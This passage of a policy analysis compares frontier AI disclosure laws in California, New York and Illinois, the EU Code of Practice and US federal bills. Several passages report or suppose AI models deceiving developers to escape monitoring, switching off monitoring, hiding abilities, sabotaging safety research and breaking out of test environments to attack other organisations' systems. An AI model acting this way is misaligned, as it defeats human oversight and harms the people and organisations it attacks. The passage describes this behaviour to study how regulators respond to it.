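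Better definitions could close part of this gap. In its yearly recommendations, the Department of Technology must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the act will cover them and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute is hard for outsiders to verify, as the mistaken public estimates for Claude show. Revenue is easier to check, at least for a company that publishes accounts. The legislature also wrote in the act that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Ball and Ramakrishnan reached a similar conclusion about their own proposal.

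### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. This version is closer to California's law than the earlier text it replaced. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the date as July 7, but the difference does not affect any of the act's deadlines.

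| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Agency in charge | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
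| Company filing on ownership and contacts | None | Every two years, or on a material change | Every year, or on a material change |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Largest fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The 72-hour limit is shorter than California's, and the new statutes also define more carefully when the period begins. California counts from "discovering" an incident, which a company might place at the end of a long investigation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts from when the company determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test.

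Suppose that on the morning of March 1, 2027 a developer finds good evidence that a model its engineers use has deceived them to escape monitoring, and that the incident meets the statutory definition. The developer must report it to New York and Illinois by the morning of March 4, and to California by March 16. In Illinois it must notify both the agency and the Attorney General. It can amend its reports as it learns more. If it never releases the model, it will not have to publish a transparency report on the model in any of the three states.

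Some smaller changes of wording also give regulators more power. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. In New York and Illinois, a developer needs the agency's agreement to replace the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries. Illinois also requires large developers to put the risk summaries in their transparency reports into a machine-readable format, which should make it easier to compare releases.

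New York's office may consider regulations that add reporting or publication requirements if it decides that they would serve safety and transparency. The act's examples are information after an incident and delivery of frameworks to the office. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparably broad power, but the office may adopt regulations that accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's if the federal standard is at least as strict.

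New York also lets developers use an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting, but they must send the state a copy of each report. Illinois lets a developer satisfy the whole act by complying with a federal regime, but only if that regime is substantially equivalent and includes independent audits.

### Filings that must stay current

The New York and Illinois laws also require a filing that California's does not. From January 1, 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model wholly or partly in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with the state office. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains almost the same rule from the same date. Developers must renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, or sooner if a frontier model changes ownership or the information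 they last reported changes materially.

The statement gives the developer's name, business names, main address and offices in the state. A privately held company lists everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more. The statement also names three contacts, the first of whom must answer the government's questions about the act. Each agency publishes a list of the developers that have filed. Large developers share the cost of running the scheme.

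These filings are the closest that any of the state laws comes to a standing record. They describe the company rather than a model, and the agency should always have a current version. A company must update them when the facts change, so it cannot postpone an update by delaying a release. The only other document that a developer has to keep current is the framework, which sets out procedures but not results. Each transparency report describes a single point in time, and nobody has to consolidate the internal-use summaries.

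However, the disclosure statement has almost no safety content. It identifies the company's owners and contacts, but it does not have to describe the abilities of the developer's models, their safeguards or past incidents. It does not even have to list the models, although transferring one triggers renewal. The result will be a public register of developers rather than the register of models that some legal scholars want.

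The material-change rule has the same limit because it applies only to the information in the statement. A privately held developer would presumably have to renew its filings in both states if a new investor bought 6% of it. It would not have to renew them if it switched off the system that monitors its most capable unreleased model, although it might have to publish a change to its framework if the framework promised such monitoring.

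New York could perhaps require safety information in the statement without a new law. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the New York State Senate's text separately allows the office to consider further reporting requirements. The office could use these powers to ask for a list of models in use, or for notice when a developer weakens a major safeguard. Illinois uses the same phrase for its own statement. A developer could reply that legislators meant the filing to identify companies, since every item they listed does so.

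Confidentiality would also be difficult. New York exempts incident reports and internal-use reports from its public records law, but the exemption does not mention disclosure statements. An office that wanted details of unreleased models would have to find another basis for keeping them secret or have them filed separately.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with technical experts in frontier model safety.

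The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents that the company publishes under the act. The company can require the review to take place on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviation, and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge have enough authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General. Officials who request access to the report also get a redacted version, so the auditor may be the only outsider who sees the unredacted material.

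Under the act's text, the audit covers compliance with "this Section", which contains the rules on the framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. Incident reports and disclosure statements are in other sections, so a late incident report would not necessarily appear in an audit. Latham & Watkins describes the audit more broadly, as a test of compliance with the act's requirements in general.

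Within that scope the audit is valuable, particularly for models used internally. Each developer must comply with its own framework, which must cover unreleased models. An auditor can therefore check the developer's promises about those models, which customers and journalists cannot do. The auditor also reads the framework, the release reports and the quarterly summaries together, and would be well placed to notice contradictions between them.

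However, the audit tests whether a company follows its own framework, and a company can fully comply with a weak one. The auditor would then have to report substantial compliance, and someone who read only the summary might take that as evidence that the models were safe.

There may also be few qualified auditors. Latham & Watkins expects financial auditors to lack the technical knowledge, and AI safety researchers to lack auditing experience or the independence the act requires. The delay until 2028 gives companies and auditors some time to prepare. It does little harm in the meantime, since large developers already publish frameworks under California's law.

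### Fines, false statements and binding frameworks

In each state, only the Attorney General can sue for the main fines, and only large frontier developers are liable for them. Smaller frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the penalty clauses do not apply to them. A large developer can be liable for a missing or inadequate document, failure to report an incident, a prohibited false statement, or a breach of its own framework. In Illinois, it can also be liable for failing to have the audit done.

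The fines are small for companies of this size. By definition, a large developer's group takes in more than $500 million a year, so California's maximum of $1 million is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. The total could be higher, because the limit applies per violation and none of the acts specifies how to count violations. If a company ignored one promised safeguard on three models for two months, the state might count one violation, three or many more, and a court would probably have to decide.

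The fine for operating without a disclosure statement is lower still. In New York and Illinois, the agency can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information, or $365,000 over a year. The agency can impose the fine after notice and a hearing, without waiting for the Attorney General to sue.

Frontier developers may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it, and large developers may not make one about whether they follow their frameworks. The rule is not limited to the documents that the acts require, so its wording could also cover a launch announcement or an interview. It exempts statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that tested a model carefully and wrongly concluded that it could not help make a weapon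 would probably not be fined under this rule.

The state's power to enforce a company's own framework may matter more. Kodama and Chen explain that the commitments in a framework are legally binding in California, so a company can be fined for breaking its published rules even though no statute required it to adopt those particular rules. The good-faith exemption covers only statements, and the acts provide no similar defence for breaking a framework. A company that honestly misunderstood its own rules might therefore be protected from a charge of lying but still be liable for breaking them.

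This arrangement can discourage ambitious promises, because a company can be fined for missing a specific safeguard it committed to, while a vaguer promise is hard to breach. None of the three laws prevents a company from promising less, and a company can lower its commitments at any time by publishing the change and a reason. New York's demand for detail should limit the vagueness somewhat.

Anyone can see that a framework or transparency report is missing, but only the agency will know that a quarterly summary is late, and perhaps only the company's staff will know that one is false. California therefore protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation or a serious danger to the Attorney General or federal authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the employee who made the report monthly updates, and share the reports with officers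 and directors every quarter. Illinois has similar protections, but New York's act has no section on whistleblowers.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had violated SB 53 came about five weeks after the act took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that chief executive Sam Altman said was the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the dispute that followed.

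The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the rating triggered a commitment in OpenAI's framework. The framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to keep them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release. If so, OpenAI broke its own framework, which violates SB 53.

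OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53." It argued that the framework requires the extra safeguards only when high cyber ability comes "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Its tests had not shown long-range autonomy, and its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed.

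Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not think OpenAI's framework was ambiguous, and the Midas Project argued that if it was, OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. The Midas Project also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. OpenAI had acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests.

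The disagreement about autonomy is hard for an outsider to settle. In the disagreement about the framework, OpenAI explained a company-wide rule in a document about one release. If the explanation only stated what the rule had always meant, OpenAI complied as long as its finding on autonomy was sound. If it changed the rule, it may have been a material modification, which would have required OpenAI to publish a revised framework and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 does not specify which document prevails when a framework and a system card differ, or whether a clarification counts as a modification. A reader who consulted only the framework would not have known how OpenAI was applying it.

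The complaint also depended on the model's release. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's promise with its conduct because the company had published a framework and then a detailed report on a model that met one of the framework's thresholds. If OpenAI had used the model only internally, any summary of the risk would have gone confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services, and the group could not have made the comparison.

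The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm, deny or comment on potential or ongoing investigations. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the act requires so little. A company can choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November 2026 for public nuisance and unfair competition over an attack by OpenAI models on the company Hugging Face (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack. This is partly because of the act's definition of an incident, under which an attack that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage is reportable only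 if the model also deceived its developer in the way the act describes. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047 as a state senator, thinks the narrower SB 53 was a mistake. OpenAI itself said in August 2026 that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

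## The European Union's Code of Practice

Under the three state laws, a developer publishes a transparency report when it releases a model and need not publish anything more about that model until it modifies it substantially. A company that signs the European Union's Code of Practice must also revise its report after the model has gone on sale. The Code is voluntary, and following it is one way for a company to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of models "with systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and secure them against attack. Systemic risks are dangers that come with the most advanced abilities and could affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

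The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) divides its Safety and Security chapter into ten commitments, two of which account for most of the routine reporting. A signatory must write a Safety and Security Framework for the whole company and a Safety and Security Model Report on each model, and send both to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers.

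The framework describes how the company assesses and limits systemic risk, and it must take account of models the company is developing or using as well as those it sells. The Code prescribes more of the framework's content than California does. A signatory must define measurable risk tiers, based at least on what a model can do, and outline the safeguards each tier would require. It must also estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier that its existing models have reached, a forecast that a system card would not normally contain.

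At least every twelve months, a signatory must check whether its framework is still adequate and whether staff have followed it, and record any departures and the reasons for them. It must do this sooner if it has grounds to think the framework is failing, for example after a serious incident. The resulting record would probably be the most revealing company-level document in the scheme, but the Code does not expressly require the company to send it to the AI Office. The office automatically receives only the framework and any updates, unredacted, within five business days of their approval by the company.

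### What a Model Report contains

The main part of a Model Report is a detailed argument that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The company must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the argument would fail. This helps a regulator because the company has committed in advance to which events should make it reconsider.

The company reports all test results relevant to systemic risk, explains how it ran and scored the tests, and compares the risk when safeguards are in place with what the model can do when testers try to draw out its full capabilities. For each relevant test, it supplies at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, which makes it harder to show only flattering examples. It attaches any available reports from outside evaluators or justifies not using any.

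The report also covers internal use. A signatory must describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, including "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". The AI Office should learn from the report if a released model also writes training code for its successor. The signatory must describe the versions in use as well as those on sale, and this seems to include versions with fewer safeguards that only its staff can access.

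The company must outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including how more advanced models may differ from its current ones. It must also report developments that materially change the risk landscape, such as a new architecture that makes training much more efficient. The AI Office therefore gets some information about unreleased models, but only as a high-level description of plans.

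A signatory must give the AI Office access to the report by the time it places the model on the EU market. If the office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can take up to 15 more business days, but it must immediately send an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any changes to the risk landscape. It can redact the report only where national security law requires. It has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and it can remove sensitive commercial information from that summary.

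A single report can cover several models if the risk assessment for one of them cannot be understood without the others. Shared safeguards might meet that test, but a shared brand name or launch date would not. A company can also cite information it has already given the AI Office instead of repeating it, so a second report can be shorter than the first.

### Updating the report

A signatory must update a Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its argument for the model's safety. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, a change in how people use the model, a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one, and an increase in the compute the model uses to answer questions. A rule that applied only to new models would probably not cover an increase in compute.

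The deadline for updating the report depends on what prompted the update. If the company is deliberately changing a model on the market, it must finish a new risk assessment and update the report before customers get the new version. In other cases, such as a discovery about a model already on the market, it has "a reasonable amount of time". The company must give the AI Office access within five business days of approving the update internally, so a slow approval would also delay the office's access.

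A company must update the reports for its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. Under the first exception, a model that its developer has not changed would never need a six-monthly update, so the rule is mainly a check on changes that the company did not consider serious enough to report at the time.

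The rule on updating also depends on what counts as the same model, which the American laws mostly leave to companies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's life as beginning with its large pretraining run, and anything the same developer later builds from that run as the same model, before and after release. If developers sell later stages of one run under new version numbers, as Nesov suspects, several products could share one report that the company keeps extending. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

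Companies must report serious incidents separately, and the deadline depends on the harm. A company has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Unlike California's rule, this one covers the theft of a model's weights even if nobody is hurt. The company must follow up at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

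### Similarly safe or safer models

The Code reduces the work for a model that resembles one already assessed. The company compares the model with a "safe reference model", usually one of its own that has been through the full assessment and whose report the AI Office has received. The new model is "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for it to cause that kind of harm.
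- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no other difference, including in safeguards, that would materially raise the risk.

Suppose that Birch, a hypothetical developer, releases a large model in January 2027 with a full Model Report. In May it wants to sell a smaller, cheaper model, trained in a separate pretraining run of 8 × 10^24 operations. That is below the EU threshold, but Birch also trained the small model on private text written by the large one, and generating that text took another 6 × 10^24 operations. The European Commission's guidelines count compute used to generate private synthetic data, even for samples the developer discarded. The total is 1.4 × 10^25, so the Act presumes systemic risk. Birch could try to convince the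 Commission that the small model falls well short of the most advanced ones, which would exempt the small model from these duties, but assume that it does not.

Birch then compares the models on the four risks that every signatory must assess, using invented scores out of 100:

| Risk | Large model | Small model | Similarly safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 62 | 44 | Yes |
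| Loss of human control | 48 | 35 | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | 40 | 40 | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | 55 | 61 | No |

For the first three risks, Birch does not have to bring in outside evaluators or give independent researchers free access to the model after release. Both duties do apply to cyberattacks, because Birch trained the small model heavily on code, which made it better at hacking. Birch could argue that the six-point gain is too small to materially raise the risk, but it would have to defend that argument in writing to the AI Office.

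Birch must still write a Model Report for the small model and justify each comparison in it. It can refer to the January report for safeguards that the two models share. It cannot use the similarity exception to skip six-monthly updates, because that exception requires the model to be similarly safe for every risk the company has identified. The Code is less clear about whether Birch must publish a summary. It exempts a "similarly safe or safer model" from publication but doesn't specify what happens when a model meets that standard for three risks and not for a fourth.

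The comparison also depends on how Birch releases each model. If customers could download the small model but use the large one only through Birch's servers, they might be able to remove the small model's safeguards. Its lower benchmark scores would then be weak evidence of its safety, and it would probably fail the third condition for several risks.

Suppose that in October Birch discovers that the large model can help with biological weapons in a way its tests missed. If the large model no longer qualifies as a safe reference for that risk, Birch has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped on the small one. This sensibly protects against basing one assessment on another that turns out to be wrong, though Birch could keep selling the small model in the meantime if it still had grounds to consider that model's risks acceptable.

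One weakness of the rule is that a company can use any model that went on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025 as a reference, even if nobody wrote a Model Report on it, as long as the company knows the model well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The benchmark condition reduces the risk from this exception, since a model that scores no higher than one from mid-2025 is unlikely to be near today's frontier.

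### What the reports leave out

The updating rules come close to creating a standing record of a company's leading models. Every six months, the company repeats the full risk assessment and updates the whole report, with a version number and a log of what changed and why. The AI Office can therefore tell which account of a model is current, which is hard to tell from OpenAI's framework and its GPT-5.3-Codex card. Reports on older and weaker models can go much longer without an update, and the Code doesn't require anyone to combine the reports into an account of the company.

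Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, described a similar difficulty with incident reports. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The AI Office had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, which were in Europe and which models were responsible. Some of the gaps arose because the companies, in her account, do not always know what their agents are doing. A company-wide report could have given the number of incidents, though not facts that the company itself lacked.

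The largest omission is models that never reach the EU market. A Model Report is due when a company places a model on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The European Commission's guidelines narrow the gap by treating internal use as placing on the market if it is essential to providing a product or service to others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that screens customers' requests for a chatbot would probably count, but one that only helps researchers design the next model might not, even if it is the company's most capable model.

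A signatory's other commitments apply to some unreleased models. The company must assess risk throughout development, protect unreleased weights, and decide whether to go ahead with developing or using a model as well as selling it. But it does not have to send the AI Office a report on a model until the model is close to going on the market. For unreleased models, the framework covers only procedures, and the company's plans for the next six months appear in reports on models it already sells.

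Although the chapter calls its reports "Model Reports," it also addresses risks that belong to no single model. It requires background checks on staff who might gain access to unreleased weights, and asks companies to assign responsibility for risk at board and executive level. Companies must also consider interactions with other AI models as a source of risk. In Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of two models that are dangerous only together, a careful signatory should notice the danger while assessing either one. If neither assessment made sense alone, the company could write one report on both.

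The chapter is less suited to theft of research secrets. Its security measures concentrate on model weights and the systems that hold them, not on training methods. A company might have to update a Model Report if such a theft changed the risks from one of its own models. But the main danger would come from whatever the thief trained, and a report on the company's own products is not a natural place to cover that.

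### Signatories and the Commission's powers

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that xAI signed only the safety chapter and that Meta did not sign.

Meta still has to obey the Act. A company that has not signed the Code must show the AI Office by other means that it meets its obligations, for instance by analyzing the gaps between its own measures and the Code's. It can expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because the office knows less about how the company works. For signatories, the Commission will concentrate on checking whether they follow the Code, and it may reduce a fine to reflect commitments they have kept. Signing does not prove compliance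 with the Act. Breaking a commitment in the Code is not always punishable, because the fines are for breaches of the Act, whereas California can penalize a developer for breaking its own framework.

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, access models for testing, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

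A regulation in force since August 10, 2026 sets out how companies must give the Commission technical access to a model and how they can respond to its preliminary findings before any fine. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the regulation.

The Commission may struggle to use these powers at scale. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gives a similar figure for all AI Office staff working on AI safety. These few dozen people would have to read unredacted reports from every signatory, check six-monthly updates and pursue incidents. Their work would be easier if companies referred to their earlier reports instead of repeating them.

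### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies within a month of gaining its new powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests to August 24 and notes that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on August 26 in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mondaq describes two sets of questions, one about safety, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and the other about copyright and training data.

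On September 11, a Commission spokesman, asked about OpenAI's agents, warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that models had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. The AI Office later sent the two companies more detailed questions about these incidents and received their answers on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

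Bloomberg has since reported that the Commission plans formal investigations of both companies. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, which summarises the report, says the investigations could begin in December 2026 or be delayed until January. The Commission confirms only that it has requested information and is assessing the replies. It has not announced a fine or ordered a company to withdraw a model.

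An investigation would test how far the Act applies to a company's research. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models on the market, and the Commission accepts that it will not apply the rules during testing. But an official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the Act does apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. On that reading, the Commission could punish a company for failing to contain an unreleased model, even though the company was never required to give it a Model Report on that model.

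The guidelines define a model broadly, which might give the Commission another argument. If an unreleased version came from the same pretraining run as a product on sale in the EU, the Commission could treat the test as part of that product's life, during which the duty to assess and reduce risk already applied. This argument would not cover a model from a new pretraining run, but the incident might still oblige the company to update its reports on similar models it was already selling.

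## Federal proposals and commitments in the United States in 2026

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI disclosure, but two House members have drafted a detailed one. On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Seven weeks later they turned the draft's frontier-model part into a bill, the FRONTIER Act. Both texts keep the states' mix of company-level and per-release duties and add a federally licensed verifier, who would report on the whole company at least every six months.

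### The June draft

The draft covered only developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had gross revenue above $50 million, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), a comparison with the state laws by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. The state laws set no minimum revenue for their basic duties. A start-up with $40 million in revenue and a model above the compute threshold would therefore have had no duties under the draft, while California requires it to publish transparency reports and report incidents. The heavier duties began at $500 million in revenue, as they do in the states.

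| Duty in the June draft | Attached to | Who owes it | What makes it due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The company | Large developers | Coverage by the law, a yearly review, or a material change |
| Transparency report | The release | All frontier developers | Deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Confidential report on internal-use risk | The company | Large developers | Catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models |
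| Incident report | The event | All frontier developers | Discovery of an incident: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Audit by a licensed verifier | The company | Large developers | One year after enactment, then every six months |
| Supplemental report by the verifier | The company | The verifier | New facts that undercut an earlier finding |

Only the transparency report depends on a release. Every other duty in the table could still apply to a developer that trained a powerful model and kept it for its own engineers.

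The draft would have gone beyond the state laws mainly by requiring large developers to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal AI testing body. The verifier would have checked whether the company was following the law and its framework and whether its precautions were adequate, whereas an Illinois audit covers only compliance.

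Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, sees the licensing power as the draft's advantage over Illinois's approach. Auditors in Illinois will compete for fees from the companies they audit, and he expects them to do so by being lenient. A federal agency could write conflict-of-interest rules and withdraw a licence. The draft also let the Commerce Department set minimum quality standards for frameworks and system cards. To show why these are needed, Bullock cites xAI, which he thinks complies with California's law with a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms.

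He also found a gap in the audit section. The government could penalise a developer for failing to hire a verifier or for withholding records, but it was unclear what would happen if the verifier found the developer's precautions inadequate, so a developer might comply with the law despite a bad report.

The proposed federal fines were up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. FPF thinks this may be weaker than state law, because it caps a continuing violation at $1 million a day and the state acts set no such cap. But counting by the day would probably make fines larger in practice. If a company ignored a promised safeguard for two months, the federal maximum would be about $60 million, whereas a California court might find a single violation and impose at most $1 million.

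The draft left out the ownership and contact filings that New York and Illinois require, but this would have been a modest loss because those filings contain little about safety. The sections on transparency and auditing would have lapsed after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's note. The first audit would have been due after one year and the rest at six-month intervals, so each company would have had only four or five audits.

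### What the July bill changed

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The bill replaces the two revenue thresholds with three tiers (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The upper two depend on revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months, and each tier also carries the duties of those below it.

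| Tier | What brings a company in | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Training, or starting to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | Also revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Framework, yearly compliance audit, quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, registration |
| Very large | Also revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

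Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested replacing training compute with spending as the test. The bill adds spending as a further condition, so it would not cover a company that keeps every model below 10^26 operations, however much the company spends. Because of the revenue condition, a laboratory with no products could spend several billion dollars, train a very large model and remain in the lowest tier. It would then have to report only on releases and incidents, or only on incidents if it released nothing. A spending test alone would have placed it in a higher tier.

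The bill also lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them. The department must consider gains in algorithmic efficiency, even though these are a reason to lower the thresholds. If new Claude models mostly stay below 10^26 operations, as they did in 2026, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

The company-level part is stronger than in the June draft. The ownership filing is back, with yearly renewal and a fine of $10,000 a day for operating without one, ten times the state figure. Large developers must send a summary of internal-use risk every three months unless the department agrees to another schedule. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe it occurred. Unlike California's, the definition of an incident covers the theft of a model's weights even if nobody is hurt. It also again covers a model deceiving its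 developer, which the June draft had left out. The fines apply to frontier developers of every size, while the states can fine only large ones.

The requirements for release reports changed less. A report must include the results of each assessment of catastrophic risk, and the summaries must be machine-readable. If a developer first deploys a model to customers under a confidentiality agreement for security reasons, it can send the report to the department and publish it later. The department must write minimum requirements for frameworks, but the bill mentions only formats and procedures for release reports. Bullock had praised the power to set a minimum quality for both documents.

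As in California, each large developer would explain in its framework when a changed model needs a new report, but the department would also have to set criteria for a "substantial modification" within 180 days of enactment. The bill itself defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how the developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing the weights, that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Letting a model use much more compute on each task might qualify. Further training that makes the model more capable does not clearly fit, unless the result counts as a "new" model, which the bill does not define.

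The bill's general rule against false statements is narrower than its state equivalents, which forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. The bill's rule covers only statements in transparency reports that the developer knows to be inaccurate, so it would not cover a misleading claim in a launch interview.

### The verifier's account of the company

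For very large developers, the verifier's assessment would be the closest equivalent in American law to a company-wide safety report. It must cover the company's framework, its governance, and how it monitors and addresses risks, and it must include internal use. The verifier sends the report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company cannot negotiate the text before the government sees it. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the department a response with its framework and the verifier's opinion of its planned corrections attached. The response does not have to include or list the company's release reports.

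The reports cover the company, but their standard applies to individual models. Precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. To reach a conclusion about the company, a verifier must therefore weigh its models, so even this company-level report needs the kind of evidence found in a system card.

Between regular reports, the verifier must file a supplemental one within seven days of concluding that an earlier finding no longer holds, that earlier recommendations would no longer be enough, or that the company's response has become inaccurate. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would let the company decide whether a development was major enough to report. Giving that decision to an outsider with access to internal records should make the duty much harder to avoid.

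Suppose that Cedar, a very large developer, receives a favourable assessment on March 1, 2029. On April 10 the verifier concludes that a model only Cedar's engineers use can switch off the company's monitoring, and that the March finding no longer holds. The verifier must report this to Cedar and the department by April 17. If it reports on April 17, Cedar has until April 24 to tell the verifier what it will do. The verifier then has until May 1 to judge whether that is enough, and Cedar must send its response and the verifier's opinion to the department by May 8.

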